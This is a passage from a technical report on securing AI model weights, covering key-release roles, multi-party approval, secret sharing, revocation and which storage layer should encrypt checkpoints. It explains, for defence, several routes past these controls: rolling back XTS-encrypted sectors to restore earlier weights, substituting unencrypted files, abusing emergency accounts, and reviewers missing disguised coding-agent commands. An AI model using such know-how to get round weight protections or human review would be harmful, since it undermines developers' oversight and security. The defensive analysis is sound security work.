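NVIDIA tries to avoid giving any one company too much control. Its reference design lists what each party controls and what it should not get:

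| Party | Controls | Should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the contents of the protected VM and the conditions for key release | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner (the customer) | Which users and data may enter, and how long to keep records | Readable weights or model keys |
| Platform operator | The servers, firmware updates, networks and storage | Readable weights, model keys or the memory of the running program |
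| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | The tools that start and measure the protected VM | Model keys in production, unless it also runs the key service |
| Application developer | The application and its rules for users | Readable weights or model keys |
| Key-release authority | The approved measurements, the release policy and the KMS or HSM | Administration of the servers, by default |

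End users supply prompts and should not get the model's internals or any administrative control.

The key-release authority has the most power over the weights, and NVIDIA does not specify which company should take that role. The separation protects the weights only if the authority is independent of the platform operator. If a cloud provider takes both roles, it holds the encrypted files and can release the key, which is the same problem as with a cloud-run KMS.

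NVIDIA trusts the platform operator to keep the service available. The operator can still turn off the power, block the network or refuse to start the VM.

Roles also combine when a customer runs the model in its own building, where it is both the data owner and the platform operator. The customer has unlimited, unsupervised physical access to the servers, so the published attacks on Intel's and AMD's processors through the memory slot would be much easier to carry out there than in a guarded data center. A developer should therefore be more careful about which models it installs on customers' premises than about which it runs in a cloud.

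### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest, which OPAQUE released in September 2026, is a proposed format for agreeing on these roles. According to Pogorelec, the demand for it comes from customers who want to run valuable models on infrastructure they control, including national clouds that keep data within a country's borders. Once the weights leave the developer's data center, the developer has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it.

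In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes a manifest file that identifies a set of weights and contains the policy for unlocking them. The policy includes the approved software measurements and the required hardware evidence. The developer and the custodian both sign the manifest.

The custodian runs a key broker, which stores the identity of the manifest it is set to follow. This prevents someone from writing a more permissive policy, signing it with their own keys and presenting it as genuine. The broker checks a program's attestation and releases the data key only to that program.

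The signatures don't stop a dishonest custodian from taking the key from the broker and ignoring the manifest. If the customer were the custodian, the developer would again have to rely on the contract. The developer, or a company that both sides trust, should therefore run the broker and keep the wrapping key in an HSM.

OPAQUE's public tests use synthetic evidence, so they check only the software's logic. In an example Siddique ran, the broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. Pogorelec notes that this example runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, so no hardware separates them. Siddique describes passing the full test suite as a self-test, not an independent certification.

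OPAQUE's separate run on real confidential servers is more relevant to a developer's decision, but it doesn't show that the hardware would withstand an attack by its owner.

### What revocation can and cannot do

A developer can withdraw a model from a customer or partner, for example after a contract ends or a chip is found to be compromised, by telling the key service to refuse further requests. This stops future loads, but a server already running the model can continue until it restarts, and anyone who has copied the data key or the decrypted weights can keep using them.

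The Weight Custody Manifest is also meant to apply to servers that are already running. The protected program has to renew its authorization at set intervals. If a renewal fails, the program must stop answering requests and erase its key. It should also erase the decrypted weights, which would otherwise remain in accelerator memory. Siddique cautions that changing a setting in Python doesn't prove that production memory has been wiped, so the developer needs to test the erasure on the actual machines.

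The program also needs a clock that the customer cannot alter. If the program takes the time from a host the customer controls, the customer could hold the clock back so that the authorization never appears to expire.

Short intervals give the developer more control but make the customer more dependent on the key service. If an authorization lasts 24 hours and the program starts trying to renew it after 12, the model can keep running through a key-service outage of up to 12 hours. With a one-hour authorization that the program starts trying to renew after 30 minutes, an outage of little more than half an hour could stop every server.

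Even a short renewal interval may be too long if the recipient can read the weights. Copying 2 TB over a 1 Gbps connection takes 4.4 hours, and copying the 0.6 TB compressed version takes 80 minutes, both within a 24-hour authorization. Requiring renewal is therefore a way to end legitimate use, but preventing copying depends on the TEE.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Two well-known leaks involved weights that the developer had already shared. Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

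Encrypting the downloads would not have prevented either leak, because the recipients were allowed to use the models on their own machines and received weights they could read. Encryption doesn't restrict what an authorized recipient does with a decrypted file.

Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark. Such a watermark can help a developer identify the source of a leak, and the risk of exposure may deter some people, but it does not retrieve the leaked copies. Developers who publish weights deliberately also cannot withdraw access later, according to NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy.

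Attested key release might have prevented the Mistral leak if the customer needed only to run the model. It would have suited the researchers who received Meta's weights less well, since many of them wanted to inspect or modify the weights. For such work, the developer can offer access on its own servers or rely on the recipient's honesty and security.

### The customer's objection

A supplier that controls the key could stop a hospital's or an army's model from loading because of a payment dispute, a change in its usage rules or an order from its government. Even a customer that owns the servers and stores the encrypted weights on its own disks could be unable to run the model after a restart.

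The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how seriously a customer can take a supplier's influence over its models. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

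The law firm also reported that a federal court in California had ruled against the government on a parallel designation under a different law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case in October.

The dispute began over how the Pentagon could use Claude, not over encryption keys. But a supplier that controlled the keys would have particularly direct influence, because it could stop a model from loading without changing the model.

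Other customers worry about the government's influence over the supplier. Securosis, a security research firm, asked whether customers could trust Anthropic not to hand over their prompts under pressure from the Defense Department. A government could also press a supplier to withhold keys from customers in another country.

Published weights avoid this dependence. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) argues that reliance on a few suppliers is a risk, and reports that three of them account for about 88 percent of US companies' use of AI models through online interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would benefit if customers agreed. The argument is also of little use to a customer that needs a model whose developer won't publish the weights.

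The two sides could compromise by appointing an independent custodian for the keys, under a contract that lists the only grounds for refusing a key and requires notice before a refusal takes effect. The developer would keep the weights out of the customer's hands, and the customer would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill. A court or government could still compel the custodian, so they would have to choose a country whose legal system both trust. They could also run key brokers in two countries to guard against an order to stop releasing keys, but then either government might be able to force a release.

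## How many people it should take to authorize decryption

At any company that holds the keys, some employees can change the rules for releasing them. If one employee can do this alone, a thief only needs to bribe that person or steal their login. The usual remedy is *m-of-n approval*, which requires at least *m* people from a group of *n* to agree.

### What each extra approver adds

Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance each year of bribing or hacking any one approver, and each approver has a 70 percent chance of answering a request within 15 minutes. If all these chances are independent, the rules compare like this:

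| Approvals required | Chance that a thief controls enough approvers in a year | Chance of getting enough answers in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 99.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 97% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 84% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.4% | 99.99% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.01% | 99.8% |

With these invented inputs, requiring a second approver cuts the risk about fiftyfold, and the same pattern holds for other small risks. A larger pool of approvers responds faster but gives the thief more people to target.

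In practice, the chances are not independent. If one IT administrator can reset the logins of all five approvers, a thief needs to compromise only that administrator, and the risk is back to about 1 percent however many approvals the rule requires. A manager who can order subordinates to approve a request creates the same problem. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

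Two approvers from separate teams, with separately managed logins, are probably enough for ordinary changes. Requiring three of five approvers makes more sense for rare and drastic steps, such as restoring a root key or changing the approval rules, where a delay matters less.

### Letting the HSM count the approvals

The simplest design keeps the whole key in an HSM, which enforces the approval rule. Each approver signs the request with a personal key, usually stored on a smart card or security token. The HSM carries out the request only after verifying signatures from enough different people. Approvers should sign the exact change, because an intruder on the requester's computer could otherwise show them a harmless edit and submit a different one.

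This design depends on the HSM's software and settings. Anyone who can lower the required number of approvers or enroll new ones can defeat it, so those actions need joint approval too.

The major cloud HSM services offer such rules mainly for administration and recovery:

- **AWS CloudHSM**, which gives customers their own HSMs, can require at least two administrators to approve actions such as creating users. It also supports joint approval for some operations on private keys.
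- **Azure Managed HSM** uses joint approval for disaster recovery. The customer supplies at least three public keys at activation and chooses how many of the matching private keys it will take to restore the HSM elsewhere.
- **Google's single-tenant Cloud HSM** requires several administrators to approve changes to the customer's HSM instance.

These rules don't normally stop an authorized account from decrypting a data key on its own. Providers often change their products, so a developer should test which operations each rule covers.

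Ordinary cloud key services generally authorize decryption based on account and policy, without counting approvers. A developer can set up its deployment software to require two people to approve a policy edit, but must also remove administrators' permission to edit the policy directly.

### Splitting a key into shares

A developer can instead divide a key among several people using *Shamir secret sharing*, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It is better than cutting a 32-byte key in half, which would reveal 16 bytes to each person and make the key unrecoverable if either half were lost. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

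Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that numbers wrap around at 17, so 21 becomes 4. The developer picks a random slope, in this case 5, and uses the line:

*y* = 11 + 5*x*

The secret is the value of *y* when *x* is 0. The three people get the next three points:

- *x* = 1 gives 16, so the share is (1, 16).
- *x* = 2 gives 21, which wraps around to 4, so the share is (2, 4).
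- *x* = 3 gives 26, which wraps around to 9, so the share is (3, 9).

The holders of (1, 16) and (2, 4) can now recover the secret. Between their points, *x* rises by 1 and *y* changes by 4 − 16 = −12, which wraps around to 5, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11.

Someone who has only (1, 16) knows that the secret plus the slope equals 16, modulo 17. A secret of 0 fits a slope of 16, a secret of 1 fits a slope of 15, and so on through all 17 possible secrets. Because the developer chose the slope at random, every secret is equally likely. The share reveals nothing about the secret, no matter how much computing power its holder has.

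Real systems use numbers large enough to hold a 256-bit key. To require three shares, they replace the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

A dishonest holder can spoil the result by submitting a false share. If the second person gives 5 instead of 4, the calculation produces 10. That person knows the share was 1 too high and can correct the answer to 11, while everyone else has a useless key. Some versions add check values that expose false shares.

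The main weakness of key splitting is that the machine that combines the shares ends up with the whole key. An intruder on that machine can copy the key and never need the share holders again. Key splitting is therefore much better suited to rare events, such as restoring a root key's backup directly into an HSM, than to daily use.

### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

In *threshold decryption*, the holders use their shares without combining them into a key. Most versions use public-key encryption. Suppose a wrapped data key comes with a number *R*, and unwrapping it requires computing *R*¹¹, where 11 is the private key. The designers choose the numbers so that *R*¹⁷ = 1, so adding 17 to an exponent doesn't change the result.

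1. The holder of (1, 16) calculates *R*¹⁶, and the holder of (2, 4) calculates *R*⁴. They send the server these results but keep their shares.
2. The server squares the first number and divides it by the second, which gives *R*³² ÷ *R*⁴ = *R*²⁸.
3. Because *R*¹⁷ = 1, *R*²⁸ equals *R*¹¹, and the server can unwrap the data key.

Real systems use numbers so large that nobody could feasibly work out the private key from *R*¹¹. The next data key comes with a different *R*, so the holders have to cooperate again. If they also generate their shares jointly, the private key never exists in one place.

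Threshold decryption protects only the private key that unwraps the data key, because the server still receives the data key in readable form. It also requires several devices to be working at once, and its software is more complicated than an HSM's check that enough people have approved.

### What people should approve

If 1,000 servers each load the model once a day, they make 1,000 key requests a day. If two people each spent a minute on every request, they would use 33 hours of staff time a day, and they would soon stop reading the requests. A server that crashed at 3 a.m. couldn't reload the model until someone was awake to approve its request.

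A developer can let servers obtain keys automatically and ask people to approve only the events that change who or what can read the weights. The frequencies here are rough guesses for such a fleet:

| What people approve | How often | What it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decryption | 1,000 times a day | An intruder using a stolen server account to get a key | Theft from a server that has already loaded the model |
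| Changes to the key policy | A few times a month | One administrator removing the attestation requirement | Anything the existing policy allows |
| New program versions | Weekly | One engineer adding code that copies out the weights | A flaw the reviewers miss |
| Exports of readable weights or keys | A few times a month | One employee taking a copy through the official process | A copy taken some other way |

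Requiring approval for changes, program versions and exports works better for a serving fleet than requiring it for every decryption, but only if the key service checks attestations. Otherwise, an intruder with a stolen server account can get the data key without any approver seeing a request. Requiring approval for every decryption remains practical for a model that a few researchers open once a week.

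Automatic authorization can also be split between machines. A developer could give threshold shares of the key to two key services, run by different teams on different clouds, and have each check the server's attestation. An attacker who took over one service could not recover the key from its share alone. However, a forged attestation might pass both checks, so this doesn't solve the problem of weak hardware.

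NIST has separate controls for approving actions and approving changes. The one for changes, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change*, requires two people to authorize changes to the systems and information an organization selects. The draft SL5 standard builds on the one for actions, AC-3(2), which NIST calls *dual authorization*. Thiergart and colleagues tell each developer to choose which actions need two people, especially those that involve the protected models or their keys. For any operation on weights, one of the two must be a custodian vetted at the highest of the standard's five levels.

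Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorization especially important because private companies cannot vet employees as thoroughly as a government can. They accept either split keys or an approval process to enforce it. Split keys are much stronger, because decrypting with them mathematically requires more than one share, whereas an administrator may be able to switch off an approval process.

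### Keeping the key service offline

Approval can also cover a period of time if the developer keeps the KMS offline between loads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "controlled availability". Staff can connect the KMS by hand, or the system can connect it automatically.

Suppose ten servers load a model once a week, all within the same ten minutes. The KMS would be online for 0.1 percent of the week, and two people could approve the whole session at once. An intruder with a stolen account would have to act during that session, when staff are watching the log.

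With 1,000 servers restarting at random times, a request would arrive every 86 seconds on average, so the KMS would hardly ever be offline. Connecting it automatically on any request would also let an intruder bring it online by sending one. The trigger should therefore depend on something the intruder does not control, such as a deployment that two people have already approved.

### What developers have published

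Anthropic gave the fullest public description of how a developer authorizes access to weights in a May 2025 report on its security measures for more capable models. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also required extra reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, and asked outside companies that host its models to have approval controls for deployments.

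The report acknowledged that Anthropic still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. An account with standing access can enter these systems without asking each time, so a second person has no chance to refuse.

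Anthropic does not claim that two-party control stops every insider. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its protections were meant to stop. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access, which includes everyone who could use the approval process.

OpenAI has published less detail. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption, multi-factor authentication and logging, but does not specify how many people must approve or which actions need approval. Its earlier post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes AccessManager, an internal tool that adds an approval step if the policy for the requested role calls for one. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How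 It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported that OpenAI required approval from several people to grant access to unreleased weights and, separately, to change infrastructure.

Both companies describe how they approve people's access. In these accounts, they don't explain whether several people must also approve a change to the policy for releasing keys to servers, which is the change a thief would most want to make.

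### How joint approval fails

Two employees can collude to steal a model, or one can pressure the other. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that a would-be thief cannot count on a particular partner. Collusion would be harder still if the system picked the second approver at random from another team.

People who see only harmless requests tend to stop looking for bad ones. Anthropic had employees review commands written by its coding agent, Claude Code. The review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly every command was harmless. In a related case, described in Anthropic's August post, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Neither case involved keys, but an approver facing hundreds of key requests would probably behave the same way, which is another reason to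 ask for approval rarely.

After an urgent security patch, servers may be unable to load the model until someone approves the new version. NIST warns organizations to consider such delays where safety depends on an immediate response. Many companies keep an emergency account for this purpose, but if one person can use it alone, that person can bypass any rule requiring more approvers. An attacker might cause an outage to get staff to use the account. Emergency access should therefore still take two people, expire within hours and alert everyone in the approval group. However, one person should be able to disable a wrapping key immediately to stop key releases, because others can re-enable it after a false alarm, and waiting for a second approver could give an attacker time to steal weights that nobody can recall.

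**Lost shares.** In the two-of-three example, the key survives the loss of one share but not two. When someone leaves, the remaining holders can issue new shares of the same secret from a new line, such as 11 + 8*x*. The new shares are (1, 2), (2, 10) and (3, 1). Combining the old share (1, 16) with the new share (2, 10) gives 5 instead of 11. But two former employees who kept their old shares could still recover 11. If that is a realistic threat, the developer has to replace the key itself. An HSM that counts approvals avoids this problem, because the remaining approvers can delete a departed colleague's account.

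### Drills that would show which design works

A developer should test for ways around the approval process as well as the process itself, as an incident at Anthropic's suppliers shows. Contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for using models over the internet, and used models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights, so the incident did not test the controls on them, but the key let the contractors use models without asking for approval.

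A developer could run four drills with a dummy model and test keys:

- **Fake requests.** Testers mix harmful requests with genuine ones and count how many the approvers accept. If approvers reject all of 60 harmful requests, the true acceptance rate is probably below 5 percent.
- **One stolen account.** Testers get a single administrator's login and try to release a key, lower the number of approvals, or take over a second approver's account.
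- **Missing people.** Without warning, at night, the developer declares some approvers unreachable and some shares lost, then measures how long recovery takes.
- **Matching the logs.** Staff compare every key release with an approved policy and program version. Any release without a match reveals a bypass.

If testers with one account repeatedly get around an HSM's approval count by changing its settings, that favors threshold decryption. If threshold decryption often fails because too few devices are working, the HSM is the better choice. For split keys, testers should search the machine that combined the shares for a leftover copy of the key. If they find one, the developer should combine shares only inside an HSM.

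## Which storage layer should encrypt weights and caches

The part of the system that encrypts the weights affects who needs approval to read them, because approval rules apply only to people and programs that have to request a key. If a disk or file system decrypts the weights automatically, any program with permission to open the file can read them without contacting the key service.

### Five places to encrypt

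A developer can encrypt weights in the drive, in the disk volume (the part of the operating system that presents a drive or network disk as numbered sectors), in the file system, in the storage service, or in the program that writes the checkpoint. Typical products compare like this:

| Layer | Where the data key is during use | Where readable data first appears on loading | Detects tampering? | Whom it stops |
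|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | The drive's controller | The drive's output to the server | Rarely | A thief with a powered-off drive |
| Disk volume | The server's kernel | The server's memory | Not by default | The same thief, and anyone who copies a network disk from the storage side |
| File system | The server's kernel | The operating system's file cache | No, with Linux's built-in encryption | The same attackers, and intruders on a server where nobody has unlocked the directory |
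| Storage service | The service's machines | The service's machines | Usually | A thief with the service's drives, and accounts that may read files but not use the key |
| Checkpoint program | The program's memory | The program's memory | Yes, with authenticated encryption | Anyone who gets the file without permission to use the key, including storage administrators |

The first four are popular because existing programs work without changes. Developers can also combine layers. Google Cloud, for example, encrypts each chunk of data in its storage systems with a separate key, then encrypts it again in the drives.

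### Why XTS does not detect altered weights

Most disk encryption, including BitLocker and many self-encrypting drives, uses AES in *XTS mode*. As Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, explain, XTS divides each disk sector, usually 4,096 bytes, into blocks of 16 bytes and encrypts each block separately:

*C* = E(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

*P* is the original block, *C* is the encrypted one, E is AES with the data key, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. *T* depends on a second key, the sector number, and the block's position in the sector, so the same data encrypts differently in different places. The result is as long as the original, which suits a disk with no spare room but leaves no space for an authentication tag.

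Without an authentication tag, if an attacker changes an encrypted block, the computer decrypts it to 16 random-looking bytes and reports no error. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, those bytes hold eight weights. Most weights have a magnitude below 1, but a random bfloat16 value has a 37 percent chance of a magnitude above 10 billion, so the model would probably produce nonsense and someone would notice. In a 4-bit model, the same block could hold 32 weights, and any random value is a normal one for that format, so the damage could go unnoticed.

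An attacker can tamper more precisely by putting old data back. Because *T* depends only on the position, an old encrypted block still decrypts correctly if the attacker returns it to the same place. Someone who copied the disk before the developer overwrote a model could restore chosen parts of the earlier weights, perhaps from before the model's safety training, without knowing the key. This works only if the new version occupies the same sectors under the same key. Linux's file encryption normally gives each new file its own key, which limits the attack to files that a program overwrites in place.

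Comparing two copies of a disk also shows which 16-byte blocks have changed, as *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version* (2018) notes.

A 2025 draft of the XTS standard would limit how much data one pair of keys may encrypt, to between 1 and 256 tebibytes. At the lower limit, a 14 TB checkpoint would need 13 pairs. The limit guards against a rare coincidence between two blocks that would let an attacker who can write to one of them choose the contents of the other. Brož and Sedláček estimate the chance of this coincidence at about 1 in 2⁵³ after 1 tebibyte, and point out that the limit would not protect against a thief who has stolen the drive. They consider authenticated encryption a strong candidate where the device has room to store authentication tags.

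An enhancement to NIST's control for stored data, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-28*, calls for cryptography to prevent both disclosure and modification, but XTS prevents only disclosure. Some disk software can store an authentication tag for each sector, but an attacker could put back an old sector with its old tag. A simpler remedy for weights is to check a signed hash of the whole file on every load.

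### One model's path through a cluster

Suppose 1,000 servers run the 2 TB model in pairs. The cluster downloads the model once from the object store to a shared file system, and each server copies its half to a local solid-state drive. If each server downloaded its half directly, the object store would have to send 1 petabyte instead of 2 TB.

With encryption below the program, the weights are decrypted and encrypted again at every stage:

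1. The object storage service decrypts the file and sends it over an encrypted connection.
2. A staging program writes the readable file to the shared file system, whose drives encrypt it under another key.
3. Each server reads its half and writes it to the local drive, where the disk volume encrypts it under a third key.
4. When the loading program opens the file, the kernel decrypts it into the file cache, where it can remain after the program exits.

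The weights are therefore readable on the storage service's machines, the staging machine, the file servers and all 1,000 servers. Any process with permission to read the mounted file can copy it, including a backup tool or a hijacked container that shares the disk. None of these processes contacts the key service, because the server unlocked the disk at startup.

If the checkpoint program encrypts the weights, the same encrypted chunks pass through all four stages, so a backup tool copies only encrypted data. Every program that reads the weights has to get the data key, so attestation and approval rules apply to each of them and the KMS logs each load. But every loader, converter and evaluation script has to support the encrypted format. If some don't, staff will probably start saving decrypted copies for convenience.

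The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that existing standards do not sufficiently cover access to checkpoint systems or the integrity of checkpoints. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. If the program encrypts checkpoints itself, fewer storage systems need that treatment, although an attacker with access to storage can still delete files.

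### File formats for encrypted weights

Many developers store weights in Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face contributed to the Linux Foundation in March 2026, according to PyTorch. A Safetensors file has a header that lists the *tensors* (blocks of numbers, such as one matrix of weights), followed by the numbers themselves, which the format does not encrypt.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) adds encryption to this format. It encrypts each tensor with its own random data key and wraps that key with a master key. The header stays readable so that existing tools can find each tensor, but a digital signature covers it, including every tensor's nonce and tag. If an attacker swaps two tensors, the tags no longer match. This adds only 178 KB to a model with 32 billion parameters.

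Two details of the design are risky. When a remote key service approves a request, it sends the master key to the loader, so an intruder on one server could unwrap the data keys of every file that uses that master key. A separate intermediate key for each file, which an HSM could unwrap in one request, would limit the damage to that file. The loader also treats any file without encryption fields as ordinary Safetensors, so an attacker who can write to storage could replace the encrypted model with an unencrypted one. Setting the loader to refuse unencrypted files would prevent this.

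The released CryptoTensors library can take keys from environment variables or files. This is convenient for testing, but other programs running under the same account can often read both.

Tensorizer, a format from the cloud company CoreWeave, rejects unencrypted data if the user has asked for decryption. It encrypts weights in chunks of up to 2 MiB, each with its own authentication tag. Tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption* warns that the format does not detect reordered or missing chunks and does not authenticate the tensors' names and shapes. Checking a signed hash of the file would detect changes to any of these. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can load encrypted Tensorizer files from a disk, a web server or Amazon's object storage, according to its *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*.

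Zhu and colleagues also mention Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML, which can run encrypted models but only in certain formats and with their own software.

### Features that encryption disrupts

**Deduplication.** Storage systems save space by keeping one copy of identical data. Encrypting with random keys and nonces makes identical chunks look different, so the storage system can't find duplicates. This matters little for successive training checkpoints, because training changes nearly every weight, but a family of fine-tuned models may share most of their weights. The program can find duplicates before encrypting and store each shared chunk once. Several models then depend on the same data key, so destroying that key to delete one model would make the others unusable too.

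Encrypted data looks random and does not compress, so the program has to compress weights or convert them to fewer bits before encrypting them. Even after encryption, the sizes of the compressed chunks may reveal a little about their contents.

Some training programs save only what has changed since the last checkpoint. An encrypting program can do this by giving each changed chunk a new nonce and keeping a signed list of the chunks in each checkpoint. But a new checkpoint then relies on chunks encrypted under older data keys, so destroying an old key would make the new checkpoint unreadable. The developer can save a full copy under a new key once a day and then retire the old keys, but each full copy means writing another 14 TB. Anyone watching the storage can still see which chunks changed, which might reveal that the developer trained only certain layers.

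Safetensors supports memory mapping, which lets a program treat a file on disk as if it were already in memory, without making another copy. This still works with Linux's file encryption because the file cache holds decrypted data, according to the Linux kernel documentation. If the program decrypts the file itself, it needs memory for the decrypted copy. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with PyTorch, encryption increased the time to load a 32-billion-parameter model from 1.6 to 95 seconds and tripled peak memory use to 181 GiB.

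Those times exaggerate the difference for a first load. The test server used a hard disk, which could not have delivered 65 GB in 1.6 seconds, so the unencrypted file must already have been in the file cache. Decryption also caused little of the delay. For one tensor of about 300 MiB, it took 14 percent of the loading time, and copying the data and converting it for Python took the other 86 percent. Tensorizer avoids the extra copy by decrypting each chunk in place as it arrives.

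**Direct transfer to the accelerator.** Some systems send data from a drive to an accelerator without passing it through the CPU. Drive encryption still works with these transfers because the drive decrypts the data before sending it. Linux's file encryption allows direct reads only with *inline encryption*, which usually requires hardware that decrypts data on its way from the drive. If the checkpoint program encrypted the file, either the accelerator must decrypt the weights itself or the CPU must decrypt them in small chunks and pass them on. Using the CPU takes processor time and briefly exposes each chunk in host memory.

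Servers can fetch chunks from one another to reduce the load on the object store. If they exchange encrypted chunks, each recipient still needs the key to read them and can detect a chunk that another server has altered. However, every server then has to decrypt its own copy.

### Caching encrypted or decrypted weights

Caching encrypted weights on a local drive avoids repeated downloads, but each load still requires decryption with the data key. The developer can therefore block a load by withholding the key. Caching decrypted weights makes loading faster but removes that control.

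LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a cache of decrypted weights for SGLang, another program for running language models. A separate process keeps the weights in GPU memory after the main program crashes, and the restarted program reuses them there. For a trillion-parameter model on eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs, this cut loading time from about 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds. Most of the saving came from not having to read and prepare the files again. The test did not involve encryption.

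A running model has to keep its weights in GPU memory anyway, so this cache mainly adds exposure between runs and to other programs on the server. Before using the cached weights, the restarted program checks that its model and settings match those in the cache, which prevents wrong results but not theft. LMSYS lists security hardening as future work. Until that is done, a developer should restrict the cache process to one account and make it erase the weights when the key service withdraws permission. Storing decrypted weights on a local drive would be harder to justify, because they survive a server restart and storing them skips only the decryption step.

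Servers also store a model's intermediate results from earlier prompts in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them. The cache can reveal users' documents and conversations. *Encrypting KV cache at rest using LMCache* (Cao, 2026) describes a tool that encrypts cache entries with AES-GCM before they go to shared storage and decrypts them when they return to host memory. If an entry's authentication tag doesn't match, the server treats the entry as missing and recomputes it. Similarly, a server could download a damaged chunk of cached weights again.

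Two of the tool's limits would also matter for a weight cache. The name of each stored chunk contains a hash of its contents, so anyone who can list the files can tell when two customers have stored the same data. A hash computed with a secret key would prevent outsiders from making that comparison. The tool also derives all customers' keys from one master key, so anyone with the master key can read every customer's data.

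### How long to cache keys

Storage services can cache keys too. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes a short-lived key that the storage service uses for many objects in the same *bucket*, or storage container. This key can reduce the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent, which helps a cluster that stores each chunk as a separate object. But later requests skip the check against the KMS key policy, and the KMS log records the bucket instead of the object. The developer would need the storage service's own log to see which checkpoint someone opened.

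Programs can also cache data keys with the AWS Encryption SDK, a software library. AWS's *Setting cache security thresholds* says that developers must set a maximum age for cached keys, but the library doesn't limit how long that can be. AWS advises using the shortest time that still gives a benefit, partly because a program may keep using a cached key after the policy has changed.

Caching the data key offers little benefit when a model loads with a single key, because each load needs only one request. Keeping the key for an hour instead of erasing it after three minutes would also expose it for 20 times as long. A training program that writes many files per checkpoint has a better reason to cache a key, but only until it finishes the checkpoint.

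### When the key service is down

If a power failure restarts 5,000 servers while the KMS is unavailable, the keys and decrypted weights cached in memory are lost. Encrypted weights on local drives survive, so each server needs only its data key. Once the KMS recovers, it can handle 5,000 requests in half a second if its limit is 10,000 a second. Servers should retry at random intervals so that they don't overload the KMS when it recovers.

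The developer can prepare for a longer outage by storing two wrapped copies of the data key, each encrypted with a wrapping key in a different region. Either region's KMS can then recover the data key. This also gives an attacker two services to try, so both need equally strict access rules.

The server can also store the key in a *trusted platform module* (TPM), a security chip that can withhold the key unless the expected software has started. The server can then load the model without the KMS, but the developer can no longer refuse or log each load. A TPM is better suited to unlocking a whole disk at startup, as the documentation for the fscrypt tool suggests, than to holding the key to valuable weights.

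Google Cloud described a third approach in 2024 for the root key of its own key service. Dedicated machines keep the key only in memory, and a machine that restarts gets it from one that is still running. Google also keeps backups in case all of these machines in a region restart at once. The backups are on secure hardware at several locations, in safes that only a few employees can open. Copying a model's data key among thousands of ordinary servers would be much riskier, because an intruder on any one of them could steal it.

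The key service must also be able to start without the systems that depend on it. If its configuration were on an encrypted disk that only the service could unlock, the service could not start and the disk would stay locked.

### Which layer for which attacker

Drive encryption is enough against someone who steals or finds a drive, and it covers temporary files and other data that the checkpoint program doesn't encrypt. Volume encryption protects against someone who copies a network disk or one of its snapshots, as long as the key stays on the server.

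Encryption by the storage service is weaker against a stolen account, because the service decrypts files for any account with the right permissions. Requiring a separate permission to use the key protects against accounts with overly broad access to storage, but not against the service's operator, who controls the machines that decrypt the data.

The checkpoint program should therefore encrypt valuable weights itself, with a key the storage operator cannot use. Authenticated encryption and a signed record of the current version also protect the model from tampering. None of the five layers stops an intruder who controls the loading program. The developer needs a TEE as well as encrypted files to protect the weights from an administrator who can read a server's memory.

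## How much speed encryption costs in a large cluster

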